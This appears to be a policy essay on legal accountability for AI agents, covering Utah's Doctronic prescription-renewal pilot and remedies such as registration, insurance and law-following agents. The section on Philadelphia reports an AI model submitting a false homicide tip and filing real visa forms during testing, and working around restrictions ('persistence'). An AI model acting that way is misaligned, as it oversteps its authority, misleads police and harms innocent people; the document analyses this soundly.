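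Before using an AI tool on client work, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers the tool's mistakes, including those in work that nobody reviews. When it renews the policy, it should answer questions about AI accurately, since an insurer may cancel a policy over a false answer. A client can ask the firm for proof of cover. A chatbot user can check the liability cap before she relies on an answer. If she could lose much more than the cap, paying a lawyer to confirm one date is probably her cheapest protection.

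## The steps applied: Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which AI software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions after chatting with patients. The software is eventually meant to send renewals to pharmacies before any doctor has looked at them. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time to test whether the state should change them. The office has published its contract with Doctronic, so anyone can check who holds the licence, who signs, and who pays if something goes wrong.

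Suppose the crash victim developed a blood clot in her leg after the accident and now takes apixaban, a blood thinner. She has run out of refills, and her doctor can't see her for six weeks.

### The rules Utah set aside

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025 for a 12-month term.

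The division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the AI only renews existing prescriptions and the company keeps to the agreement. It also relaxed its telehealth rules where the AI follows the agreed steps for questioning patients and referring them to a doctor. Finally, it promised not to discipline a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

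These promises bind only the division. Every other law stays in force, and an injured patient keeps any claim she already had. Doctronic must cover the office and the division against claims arising from its work.

### Which drugs, and when a doctor steps in

The original list had 192 drugs, including amlodipine for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression, contraceptive pills and several vitamins. The trial excludes controlled substances and injections. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The state has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

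Apixaban is still eligible. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said the list contained no drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposed that Doctronic have current lab results before renewing apixaban.

To renew her prescription, the crash victim would open an account, prove her identity through an outside service and photograph the label or the bottle. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks her why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and lab tests, and compares her answers with clinical guidelines.

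The request goes to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if her answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines, or if her condition suggests a complication. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI issued the renewal. But if the software can't read the label or match her name to it, it only gives her an email address for technical support.

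### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients covered, as signed | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase one is supervised use. From phase two on, a renewal takes effect before any doctor reads it, so the AI is operating independently, with a check afterward.

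The state has since changed the first threshold. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders were already describing the rule that way in January. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will have to review 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance.

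### Who answers for a renewal

**The licence.** Nobody has licensed Doctronic's AI. Utah only suspended the penalty for practising without a licence, whereas Garfield's regulator authorised a firm. The suspension protects the company, so patients rely on the conditions attached to it for protection. If Doctronic breaks those conditions, the division can resume enforcing the law.

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor who works for Doctronic. In phase one, doctors read each request and can refuse it. Later, according to the state's FAQ, they may approve renewals through a protocol they have set for the AI. The doctor's name would then certify the process rather than a review of the individual request, and the doctor may never have heard of the crash victim.

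The FAQ promises "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which protects a doctor from discipline for merely being the named prescriber. This removes the threat to the doctor's licence that worried some of the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed. A patient could still sue the doctor, who would probably argue that he never treated her. Once phase two begins, the pharmacist may be the only licensed professional who sees the renewal before the patient takes the pills.

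**The standard of care.** The agreement sets benchmarks for the AI but doesn't settle what standard a court would apply. Accounts of ordinary care differ. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) insisted that each refill requires a reassessment, in which a clinician adjusts doses and looks for side effects and interactions. The office's May memo described much looser care. It said that in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review, that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have no history with, and that Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

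The board was describing careful practice, while the office was describing customary practice. If a court judged Doctronic by custom, the company would easily meet the standard. But a judge who reasoned as Learned Hand did about tugs without radios might decide that the custom itself was careless.

The memo concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember her, while an AI that exchanges text with her can do neither. It also accepts that missing records matter most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic handles. Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment. A requirement would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

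**The insurance.** If a wrongly renewed blood thinner caused a serious bleed, the crash victim's injury would be physical, so the rule against recovering purely financial loss wouldn't block her claim. Fortune reported that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, though the signed agreement doesn't require one. The state now requires companies in its trials to carry such insurance or insure themselves, but self-insurance can pay claims only up to the value of the company's assets.

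A malpractice policy pays what the insured party owes, so the insurer would have had very little to pay if a court had enforced Doctronic's terms of service. The office found that the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to its FAQ, companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

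Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company bears the responsibility a signing doctor would, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

**The data.** Doctronic and its doctors can see the crash victim's answers. The state gets monthly reports, with redacted excerpts from a sample of cases. Doctronic may not sell her data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even with her name removed. But its proposal, which is part of the agreement, lists training the AI on clinical outcomes as a way to improve the system, and the agreement doesn't explain how that differs from commercial use.

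The agreement exempts the AI from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients, which could matter if a patient sued. Doctronic must still log every decision, so the evidence should exist, and federal health privacy law may entitle the patient to a copy.

She might also want to keep her answers out of a lawsuit, whether her own or someone else's. Many states have a privilege for what patients tell their doctors. She has a reasonable claim to it in phase one, when a doctor reads her answers to decide on treatment, but a weaker one in phase three, when most patients' answers never reach a doctor.

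### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

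| The AI's decision | The doctor's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was overcautious | 87 |

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number of requests, but Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 200 requests, doctors would have reviewed 144 recommendations, and the 91% agreement rate would be consistent with a true rate of about 85% to 95%.

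Agreement here means only that the doctor reached the same decision as the AI, based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked the crash victim about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, a doctor reading the exchange might see nothing wrong with it. The 65 disagreements aren't necessarily mistakes by the AI, since in those cases the doctor wanted something more, such as a lab result, before approving.

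The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were checking recommendations the AI had already made. In the Pakistani trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, physicians who were also checking AI recommendations missed perhaps four in ten diagnoses when the AI was wrong. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, which would leave about 22 of the 720 that neither approved. Because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first wanted more information, the second review could only raise the approval rate. A second opinion on the 655 renewals the first doctor agreed with might have turned up some objections too. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they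 agree with each other. To test that properly, two doctors would need to judge a random sample of all requests without seeing the AI's decision or each other's.

Doctronic's own figure is higher, but it comes from urgent-care telehealth visits, not renewals. In the company's study of 500 visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, and its top diagnosis matched 81% of the time.

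### What 250 reviews can show

If doctors review 250 renewals in one drug group and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 250 renewals would be 0.988 to the power of 250, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases reviewed gives roughly the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors.

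At that rate, 1,000 renewals would include 12 serious errors. To lower the upper limit to one in 1,000, doctors would need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only six in ten, the ceiling would rise to 2%. It also assumes that the 250 cases are typical of later ones. Apixaban is in the same class as aspirin, clopidogrel and two other drugs, so if that class counts as a group, the group could pass with hardly any apixaban cases among the 250. The original threshold was much weaker, though, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug.

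The count should also restart when the AI changes. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, given how many referrals were overcautious. A looser system would presumably approve some of those 87 requests, but it might also approve some of the 193 that were appropriately referred, and reviews of the older version wouldn't show how many. TechTarget reports that Mello has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the original scrutiny again.

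Phase three relies on sampling. If 10,000 renewals a month included ten serious errors, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Sampling would show if the AI suddenly became much worse, but rare errors would mostly be found by patients, pharmacists and hospitals. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but it may not learn of the crash victim's bleed if the hospital that treats her doesn't know an AI renewed her prescription.

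The record so far is short but reassuring. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the company rated cases where the AI and doctors disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thinks are unlikely to harm typical users.

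### The doctors' objections

The medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. Its chair, Alan Smith, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's health has changed after six months.

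The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the trial met the standard of care. It also said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the board is only advisory, and that the board should have adopted its letter in a public meeting.

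That was a fair answer about the patients using the service in April, but it didn't address the board's objection to the plan, under which doctors would stop reviewing each renewal in advance once the AI has done well enough.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, wrote to the board in June to oppose letting the AI renew prescriptions autonomously without independently validated evidence. This demand is more useful than a call for suspension because the state can meet it. The independent evaluation is a start, and the state could also publish the number of cases and set the highest serious-error rate it will accept before a drug group moves to phase two.

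The strongest argument for the trial is that patients are also harmed when they don't get their drugs. The office's memo cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with people not taking medication as prescribed. Going six weeks without apixaban would put the crash victim at risk of another clot, and might well be more dangerous than an AI renewal. An emergency refill from a Utah pharmacist could cover 30 days of the gap. But the trial has yet to show how many people it helps this way, because the state planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

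The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, which now sees new proposals before the state approves them.

### First prescriptions

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the trial began, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its first term ended in October 2026. Any continuation requires a new decision by the office, according to the state's FAQ.

Utah has meanwhile approved other companies. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 requests. August AI will renew routine ones, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

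Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions, for acne. A doctor had already examined each of Doctronic's patients and chosen the drug, whereas Nolla's AI assesses the patient from photographs of the face and structured answers, then picks from a fixed set of treatments. The pilot launched in September and runs until 5 October 2027. In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, the AI will prescribe for 500 patients and a doctor will review its decisions daily. In the third, doctors will review a weekly sample.

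The state's FAQ describes stricter rules for pilots of this kind. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, a company's AI must agree with its reviewers at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", such as pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. A stage limited to 100 patients may not produce hundreds of cases, and 100 cases without an error would still be consistent with a true error rate of about 3%.

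That matters less for acne cream than it would for a blood thinner. Nolla can prescribe only creams and gels, only to adults, and not for severe acne. The state now also requires a company running such a pilot to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and a doctor must then review every prescription again. Doctronic's agreement, signed a year earlier, has no such deadline and no automatic return to full review.

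Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the ASCO article whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether an AI may prescribe or only a licensed human may. If Congress passed H.R. 238, it would settle the second question by letting an authorised AI count as a prescriber.

The state was asking the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals and with choosing a permanent system. One option on its slides resembles a doctor's career, with federally evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. This is similar to Haupt's proposal to license AI systems, but it doesn't settle who would owe the duties. Liability is still on the state's list of topics to examine.

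## Finding the duties nobody holds when agents act alone

Before Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions, Utah's regulators wrote down who would be responsible for most duties, though they left some questions open. Most people who let an AI agent act without review don't write this down, so they discover which duties nobody holds only after someone has been harmed and is looking for someone to hold responsible.

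### Four questions for each duty

It is easier to look for gaps one act at a time, because the same agent can be well covered when it drafts a letter and badly covered when it files a lawsuit. Choose one act, list the duties that a human in the role would have carried, and answer four questions about each duty:

1. Who holds it now? The answer should name a person or organisation, and the law, court rule or contract that binds them.
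2. Could that holder have prevented the act or stopped it?
3. Could the person harmed prove that the act was theirs, with evidence she can actually get?
4. Can a court or regulator reach them, either to make them pay or to stop them from doing it again?

Listing the duties is the hard part. Licensing rules, statutes and engagement letters cover the obvious ones, but professionals also do things that nobody thinks to write into a software contract. One way to find these is to imagine a particular mistake and ask what a conscientious professional would do next. For example, the American Bar Association advised in 2018 that a lawyer who makes a serious mistake must tell the client, but few people buying filing software would think to ask for that.

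Suppose the software company, which has no lawyers, again charges the crash victim $500 to prepare and file her complaint. This time its agent gets the deadline from a second agent, which it found on an online marketplace, and files a week late.

| Duty a lawyer would have carried | Who holds it now | Control over the act | Traceable | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her about a serious mistake | Nobody | – | – | – |
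| Check the law before filing | The crash victim, who is representing herself | Very little, since she can't judge the law | Yes | Yes, a judge can penalise her |
| Work out the right deadline | Whoever runs the second agent | Yes | No, the marketplace shows only an account name | Unknown |
| File on time | The software company, by contract | Yes | Yes | Only up to its $500 cap |

Each row fails for a different reason, and the reason matters because a remedy for one seldom helps with another.

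### How duties fail

In the simplest failure, **nobody holds the duty**. The software company's log shows that the complaint was filed late, but the company doesn't have to tell her unless its contract or some consumer law requires it. It has good reason not to, since she might ask for her money back. She might not find out until the court dismisses her claim months later. One sentence in the contract requiring the company to tell her would fix this. Duties that come only with a licence, such as a lawyer's duty to keep a client's secrets, are harder to replace. A contract can require the company to keep her secrets, but it can't create the privilege that keeps them out of evidence.

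**A holder without control** is easy to miss because someone is still named as responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had signaled it to close. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the manufacturer had known of a similar incident at another plant 18 months before.

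The crash victim is in that position when she certifies a complaint whose legal claims she can't evaluate, and so is a professional who has 72 seconds for each document she signs. This isn't always an accountability gap in the strict sense, because someone owes the duty and can be held accountable for it. An injured patient may even receive full compensation. But the person who pays couldn't have prevented the harm, and the people who could have prevented it have less reason to change what they do.

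Blame for signing without checking should depend on whether the signer could have slowed the work down or stopped it. A partner who accepts 400 signatures a day to increase the firm's profits chose that workload, but a junior employee who would lose her job for refusing it did not.

**An untraceable principal** is a problem in long chains of agents. The crash victim's contract is with the software company, but the wrong date came from the second agent. The technical protocols that identify agents don't show who is legally responsible for that agent. Blycha and colleagues also worry that agents from different organisations could pursue a common goal by unlawful means, such as price-fixing, without any human telling them to.

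A complete record also becomes less likely as the chain of companies gets longer. If each company in a chain of four has a 90% chance of having kept a usable record, the chance that all four did is about 66%. With ten companies it is about 35%.

**An empty sanction** means that the court can identify the right defendant but has nothing to take. The software company's cap leaves most of the loss with the crash victim. A company set up last month with $2,000 in the bank is worse, because even an uncapped judgment would recover almost nothing. Courts sometimes make the owners pay, but seldom just because the company is poor. The company also has no licence to lose, so if it is dissolved, its owner can usually start another the following week, whereas a disbarred lawyer can't open a new practice.

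The extreme case is an agent that no longer has an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person left to sue.

### Is the gap in the law or in the proof?

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt applies the economics of delegation to AI. Someone who delegates work can usually reward good results, watch the work, and punish misconduct to keep the other person honest. Kolt thinks all three methods might fail with AI agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

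A paralegal checks a filing date partly because she wants to keep her job, a motive an AI filing agent lacks. A supervisor can ask the paralegal why she chose the date and judge whether her answer makes sense, but an AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached the result. A lawsuit, which might make the paralegal more careful, comes long after the agent has repeated the same error for other clients.

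Vague instructions make this worse. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits, whether the agent may hire other agents, or when it has to ask the user. A licensed professional answers many of these questions from her training and her profession's rules, without the client having to raise them.

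Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap" in which it may be unclear who is liable when an agent causes harm, and who owns the result when it produces something valuable, such as data. They predict that without new infrastructure, unregistered agents that can copy themselves will probably cause broad economic instability. This prediction goes well beyond their evidence, since they leave empirical testing of their own scheme as an open question.

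The reply is that the law already binds whoever deploys the agent, and that it doesn't have to deter the software if it deters the company. A company can't disown a contract its software made on the ground that no human saw it. Air Canada couldn't avoid responsibility for its chatbot by treating it as a separate entity, and California has barred the defence that an AI caused harm autonomously.

Blycha and colleagues themselves give one of the better arguments for this reply. AB 316 leaves foreseeability open as a defence, but they argue that the law requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable, so a company that deploys an agent takes on its unpredictability as part of the risk. They therefore think a responsible director couldn't authorise such an agent without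 limiting its authority and keeping the power to revoke it.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that Blycha and colleagues mention as an example of harm from automated decisions, supports both sides. From 2015 the government used simple arithmetic, not AI, to estimate what welfare recipients had earned, and sent them demands for alleged overpayments. Staff had previously gathered pay records from employers, but under the scheme recipients had to prove that the estimate was wrong, often years later. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had taken about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. Existing law bound the government, as the deployer, all along, but stopping the scheme took more than four years because each person had to disprove the estimate alone.

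That fits the idea that the problem is mostly one of proof. But the reply is weaker when the law imposes a duty only on licence holders, because no amount of evidence will make that duty apply to a software company. It is also weaker when a rule depends on what someone knew, because an agent can do something that would be an offence for a person while nobody at the company knows about it.

Kolt's doubts about monitoring are also a reason to doubt how much liability can achieve. If a company can't supervise its agents well, liability makes them more expensive to run but no more careful. The company can still use cruder controls that don't require understanding how an agent reasons, such as removing its internet access, requiring approval before it submits anything, or not using it for a task at all.

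### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips about unsolved homicides. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled out a form on the site about one of the murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case."

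Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, who hadn't known about the tip, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that they called the behaviour "unacceptable", and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that officials met the company's representatives.

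By the reasoning that made Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answers, the statement to the police was Anthropic's. Claude chose the words, and no human decided to contact the police. But a machine can't be a legal party, and Anthropic built the model, set the task and gave it access to live websites. Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so there was no need to trace responsibility through a chain of suppliers.

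Whether anyone is accountable for it depends on the duty. A human tester who did the same thing would have had at least three duties: not to lie to the police, to notice that the form was real and stop, and to report the mistake promptly.

In Pennsylvania, it is a crime for a person to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing they have none. An employee who sent the same tip as Claude could be guilty. But Claude isn't a person under the statute, and no one at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it, so probably no one committed the offence. A corporation can be guilty of crimes in Pennsylvania, but here no person seems to have had the knowledge that this crime requires.

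The duty to notice and stop has a stronger legal basis. Anthropic could have tested the model on copies of websites or blocked it from submitting forms. If the tip had named an innocent man and the police had searched his home, he would have had a plausible negligence claim against a company that can pay. In this case, nobody suffered a loss to sue for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases of this kind that Anthropic has found so far as having had "minimal real-world impact".

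The innocent man would have struggled to prove his case. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the police would have had an entry in a spam folder and no obvious reason to connect it with an AI company. Anthropic found the link in its own records. A small firm that ran the same model and kept no logs might never have noticed the link, and nobody outside the firm could have pointed it out.

The remaining duty is the duty to report. It is hard to identify a general law that required Anthropic to tell the police about a tip that had harmed no one. The company did so voluntarily, and says it also briefed the White House and notified every US government agency involved in the other cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, but *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) identifies one of those cases as 20 incomplete visa applications sent to the State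 Department. Cross also writes that the White House has since demanded immediate disclosure of such behaviour from AI companies and called this "not optional". The demand isn't a statute, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The reply to Kolt holds up fairly well here, since the company that deployed the agent could be identified, controlled it and had money. But identifying the company depended on its honesty. Known incidents are also a poor guide to how common the problem is, because incidents go uncounted when companies don't look for them or don't disclose them.

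California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and other alleged attacks, arguing that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, developers will have a clearer duty to contain agents they are only testing.

### Which remedy repairs which failure

Five proposals come up repeatedly. None of them repairs every failure.

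| Remedy | Missing holder | Holder without control | Untraceable principal | Empty sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that refuse illegal orders | Partly: the agent does the duty, but doesn't answer for it | No | No | Partly: obedience doesn't depend on fear of punishment |
| Identity and registration | No | No | Yes, for registered agents | No |
| Credentials with strict liability | Yes | No, and could make it worse | Yes, for signed work | Partly: the holder has a credential to lose |
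| Compulsory insurance | No | No | Only with a fund for untraced agents | Yes, up to the policy limit |
| Limited legal personhood | Partly | No | Partly: the agent itself can be sued | Only up to what the agent owns |

The second column is almost empty because a holder without control needs more time, a smaller workload or the power to refuse, and whoever organises the work decides whether to grant these. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring them. Once its high-risk rules apply, deployers of high-risk systems will have to give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Singapore has published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents, which also asks organisations to make human accountability meaningful. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework of this kind.

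A firm can do the same without waiting for a regulator by reassigning each duty to whoever has control. If a manager sets the number of AI outputs each reviewer must approve, the manager should sign as the person responsible for the error rate.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that governments should require AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government work, to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. They were worried about "AI henchmen" that would carry out such orders. An official who wants to break the law usually needs subordinates, and some of them will refuse or report him because they have a conscience or could go to prison. He could avoid that risk by using agents trained only to obey.

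O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of persons. Older proposals to build law into software involved translating rules into code one at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues argue this is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language.

An agent built this way would protect outsiders much like a professional who can refuse to sign, and its refusal wouldn't depend on having anything to lose.

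This approach is difficult because the law is often uncertain. An agent that refused everything courts have forbidden unlicensed people to do would refuse to help a homeowner answer a foreclosure notice, and lawyers disagree about what the law forbids them to do. The approach is more workable for acts that almost everyone recognises as crimes, such as forging a signature or bribing an official.

It would also have needed a different emphasis in Philadelphia, where nobody ordered Claude to do anything illegal. Claude would have had to recognise that the form was real and that its own sentence was false. According to Fortune, Anthropic says most of the behaviour it reported was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and is changing its training to reduce this. An agent that stops when it is unsure would help in more of these cases than one that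 only knows criminal law.

Someone still has to be responsible when the agent makes a mistake. A law requiring developers to build agents this way would create that duty, but a voluntary promise would not.

### Registers, credentials and insurance

Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each of its acts against them as it happened. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority immediately. They also propose that organisations deal only with registered agents.

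With a register, the crash victim could find out who ran the deadline agent, and the police could have traced the tip without waiting for Anthropic. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would register the companies that provide agents. That register would help less when a provider has thousands of customers, because it would identify the provider but not the customer who gave the order.

Like a car's number plate, registration identifies a registered keeper but doesn't show whether he was careless or can pay. It also depends on people refusing to deal with unregistered agents. That is practical for a court's filing system or a bank, but much harder for a tip line, which takes anonymous reports and can't easily tell an anonymous witness from an unregistered agent. Blycha and colleagues accept that participants outside the scheme are one of its limits.

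Lovén suggests credentials whose holders would be strictly liable for the AI output they sign, which would fill an empty place in the table of duties more directly. If the software company had to employ a credentialed person to sign each complaint, the crash victim could sue that person without having to prove carelessness. But a credential can also create crumple zones. A company could hire the cheapest holder it could find, have her sign everything and let her go bankrupt. To prevent this, the credential would have to require that its holder can stop the system, and the company would have to be liable alongside her.

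The costs are manageable on average, but one person can't absorb them in a bad year. Suppose a holder signs 10,000 filings a year, and one in 10,000 contains an error that costs the client $200,000. The average cost is $20 a filing, but errors don't arrive evenly. About one year in twelve would bring three or more, for a bill of at least $600,000. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about strict liability for deployers, which they think would discourage people from using agents at all unless they can manage and insure the risk.

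Compulsory insurance therefore fits well with strict liability. Most countries require drivers to carry it because many couldn't pay for the injuries they cause, and a software company with $2,000 in the bank couldn't either. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent before covering it and to raise the premium after an error.

The UK goes further for road accidents. Victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers have to fund. A similar fund for AI agents would pay people who can't trace the agent that harmed them. But untraced drivers are a small share of all drivers, and insurers know roughly how many there are. Nobody knows how many AI agents would be untraceable, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims in a week. A fund would probably have to start with a narrow activity, such as filing court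 papers, where every act leaves a record.

### Suing the software itself

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, giving an entity only those that solve a practical problem. They therefore don't think the law has to decide whether an AI is really a person. An agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote or any claim to be conscious.

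The best precedent Leibo and colleagues offer is maritime law. A ship can do a great deal of damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets the injured party sue the ship itself. A court can have the ship arrested and, if the owner doesn't come forward and pay, sell it to satisfy the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating money or stop its software from running.

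This suits the ownerless agent that pays for its own servers, and it might suit the one on the marketplace if that agent had an account a court could freeze. But a ship is valuable, is hard to hide and can be in only one port at a time. An agent may have $300 in its account, and anyone with a copy of the software can restart it elsewhere, so arresting it would stop one copy and recover almost nothing for the claimant.

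The greater risk is that companies would use the status to protect themselves. If the crash victim could sue the agent, the software company would argue that she should sue it instead of the company, and would make sure the agent owned nothing. Air Canada tried an informal version of that argument about its chatbot. To avoid this, the law would have to preserve claims against the people who built and ran the agent alongside any claim against the agent itself.

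Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies in the state to recognise artificial intelligence or bodies of water as legal persons. The ban on personhood for bodies of water is aimed at cases like New Zealand's Whanganui River, another example used by Leibo and colleagues, which became a legal person in 2017. The river can't instruct a lawyer, so the New Zealand law appoints two people to act on its behalf. An AI agent might be able to draft its own defence, but a court would still want people it could find and hold to an undertaking. If there are such people, the court could require them to carry the insurance.
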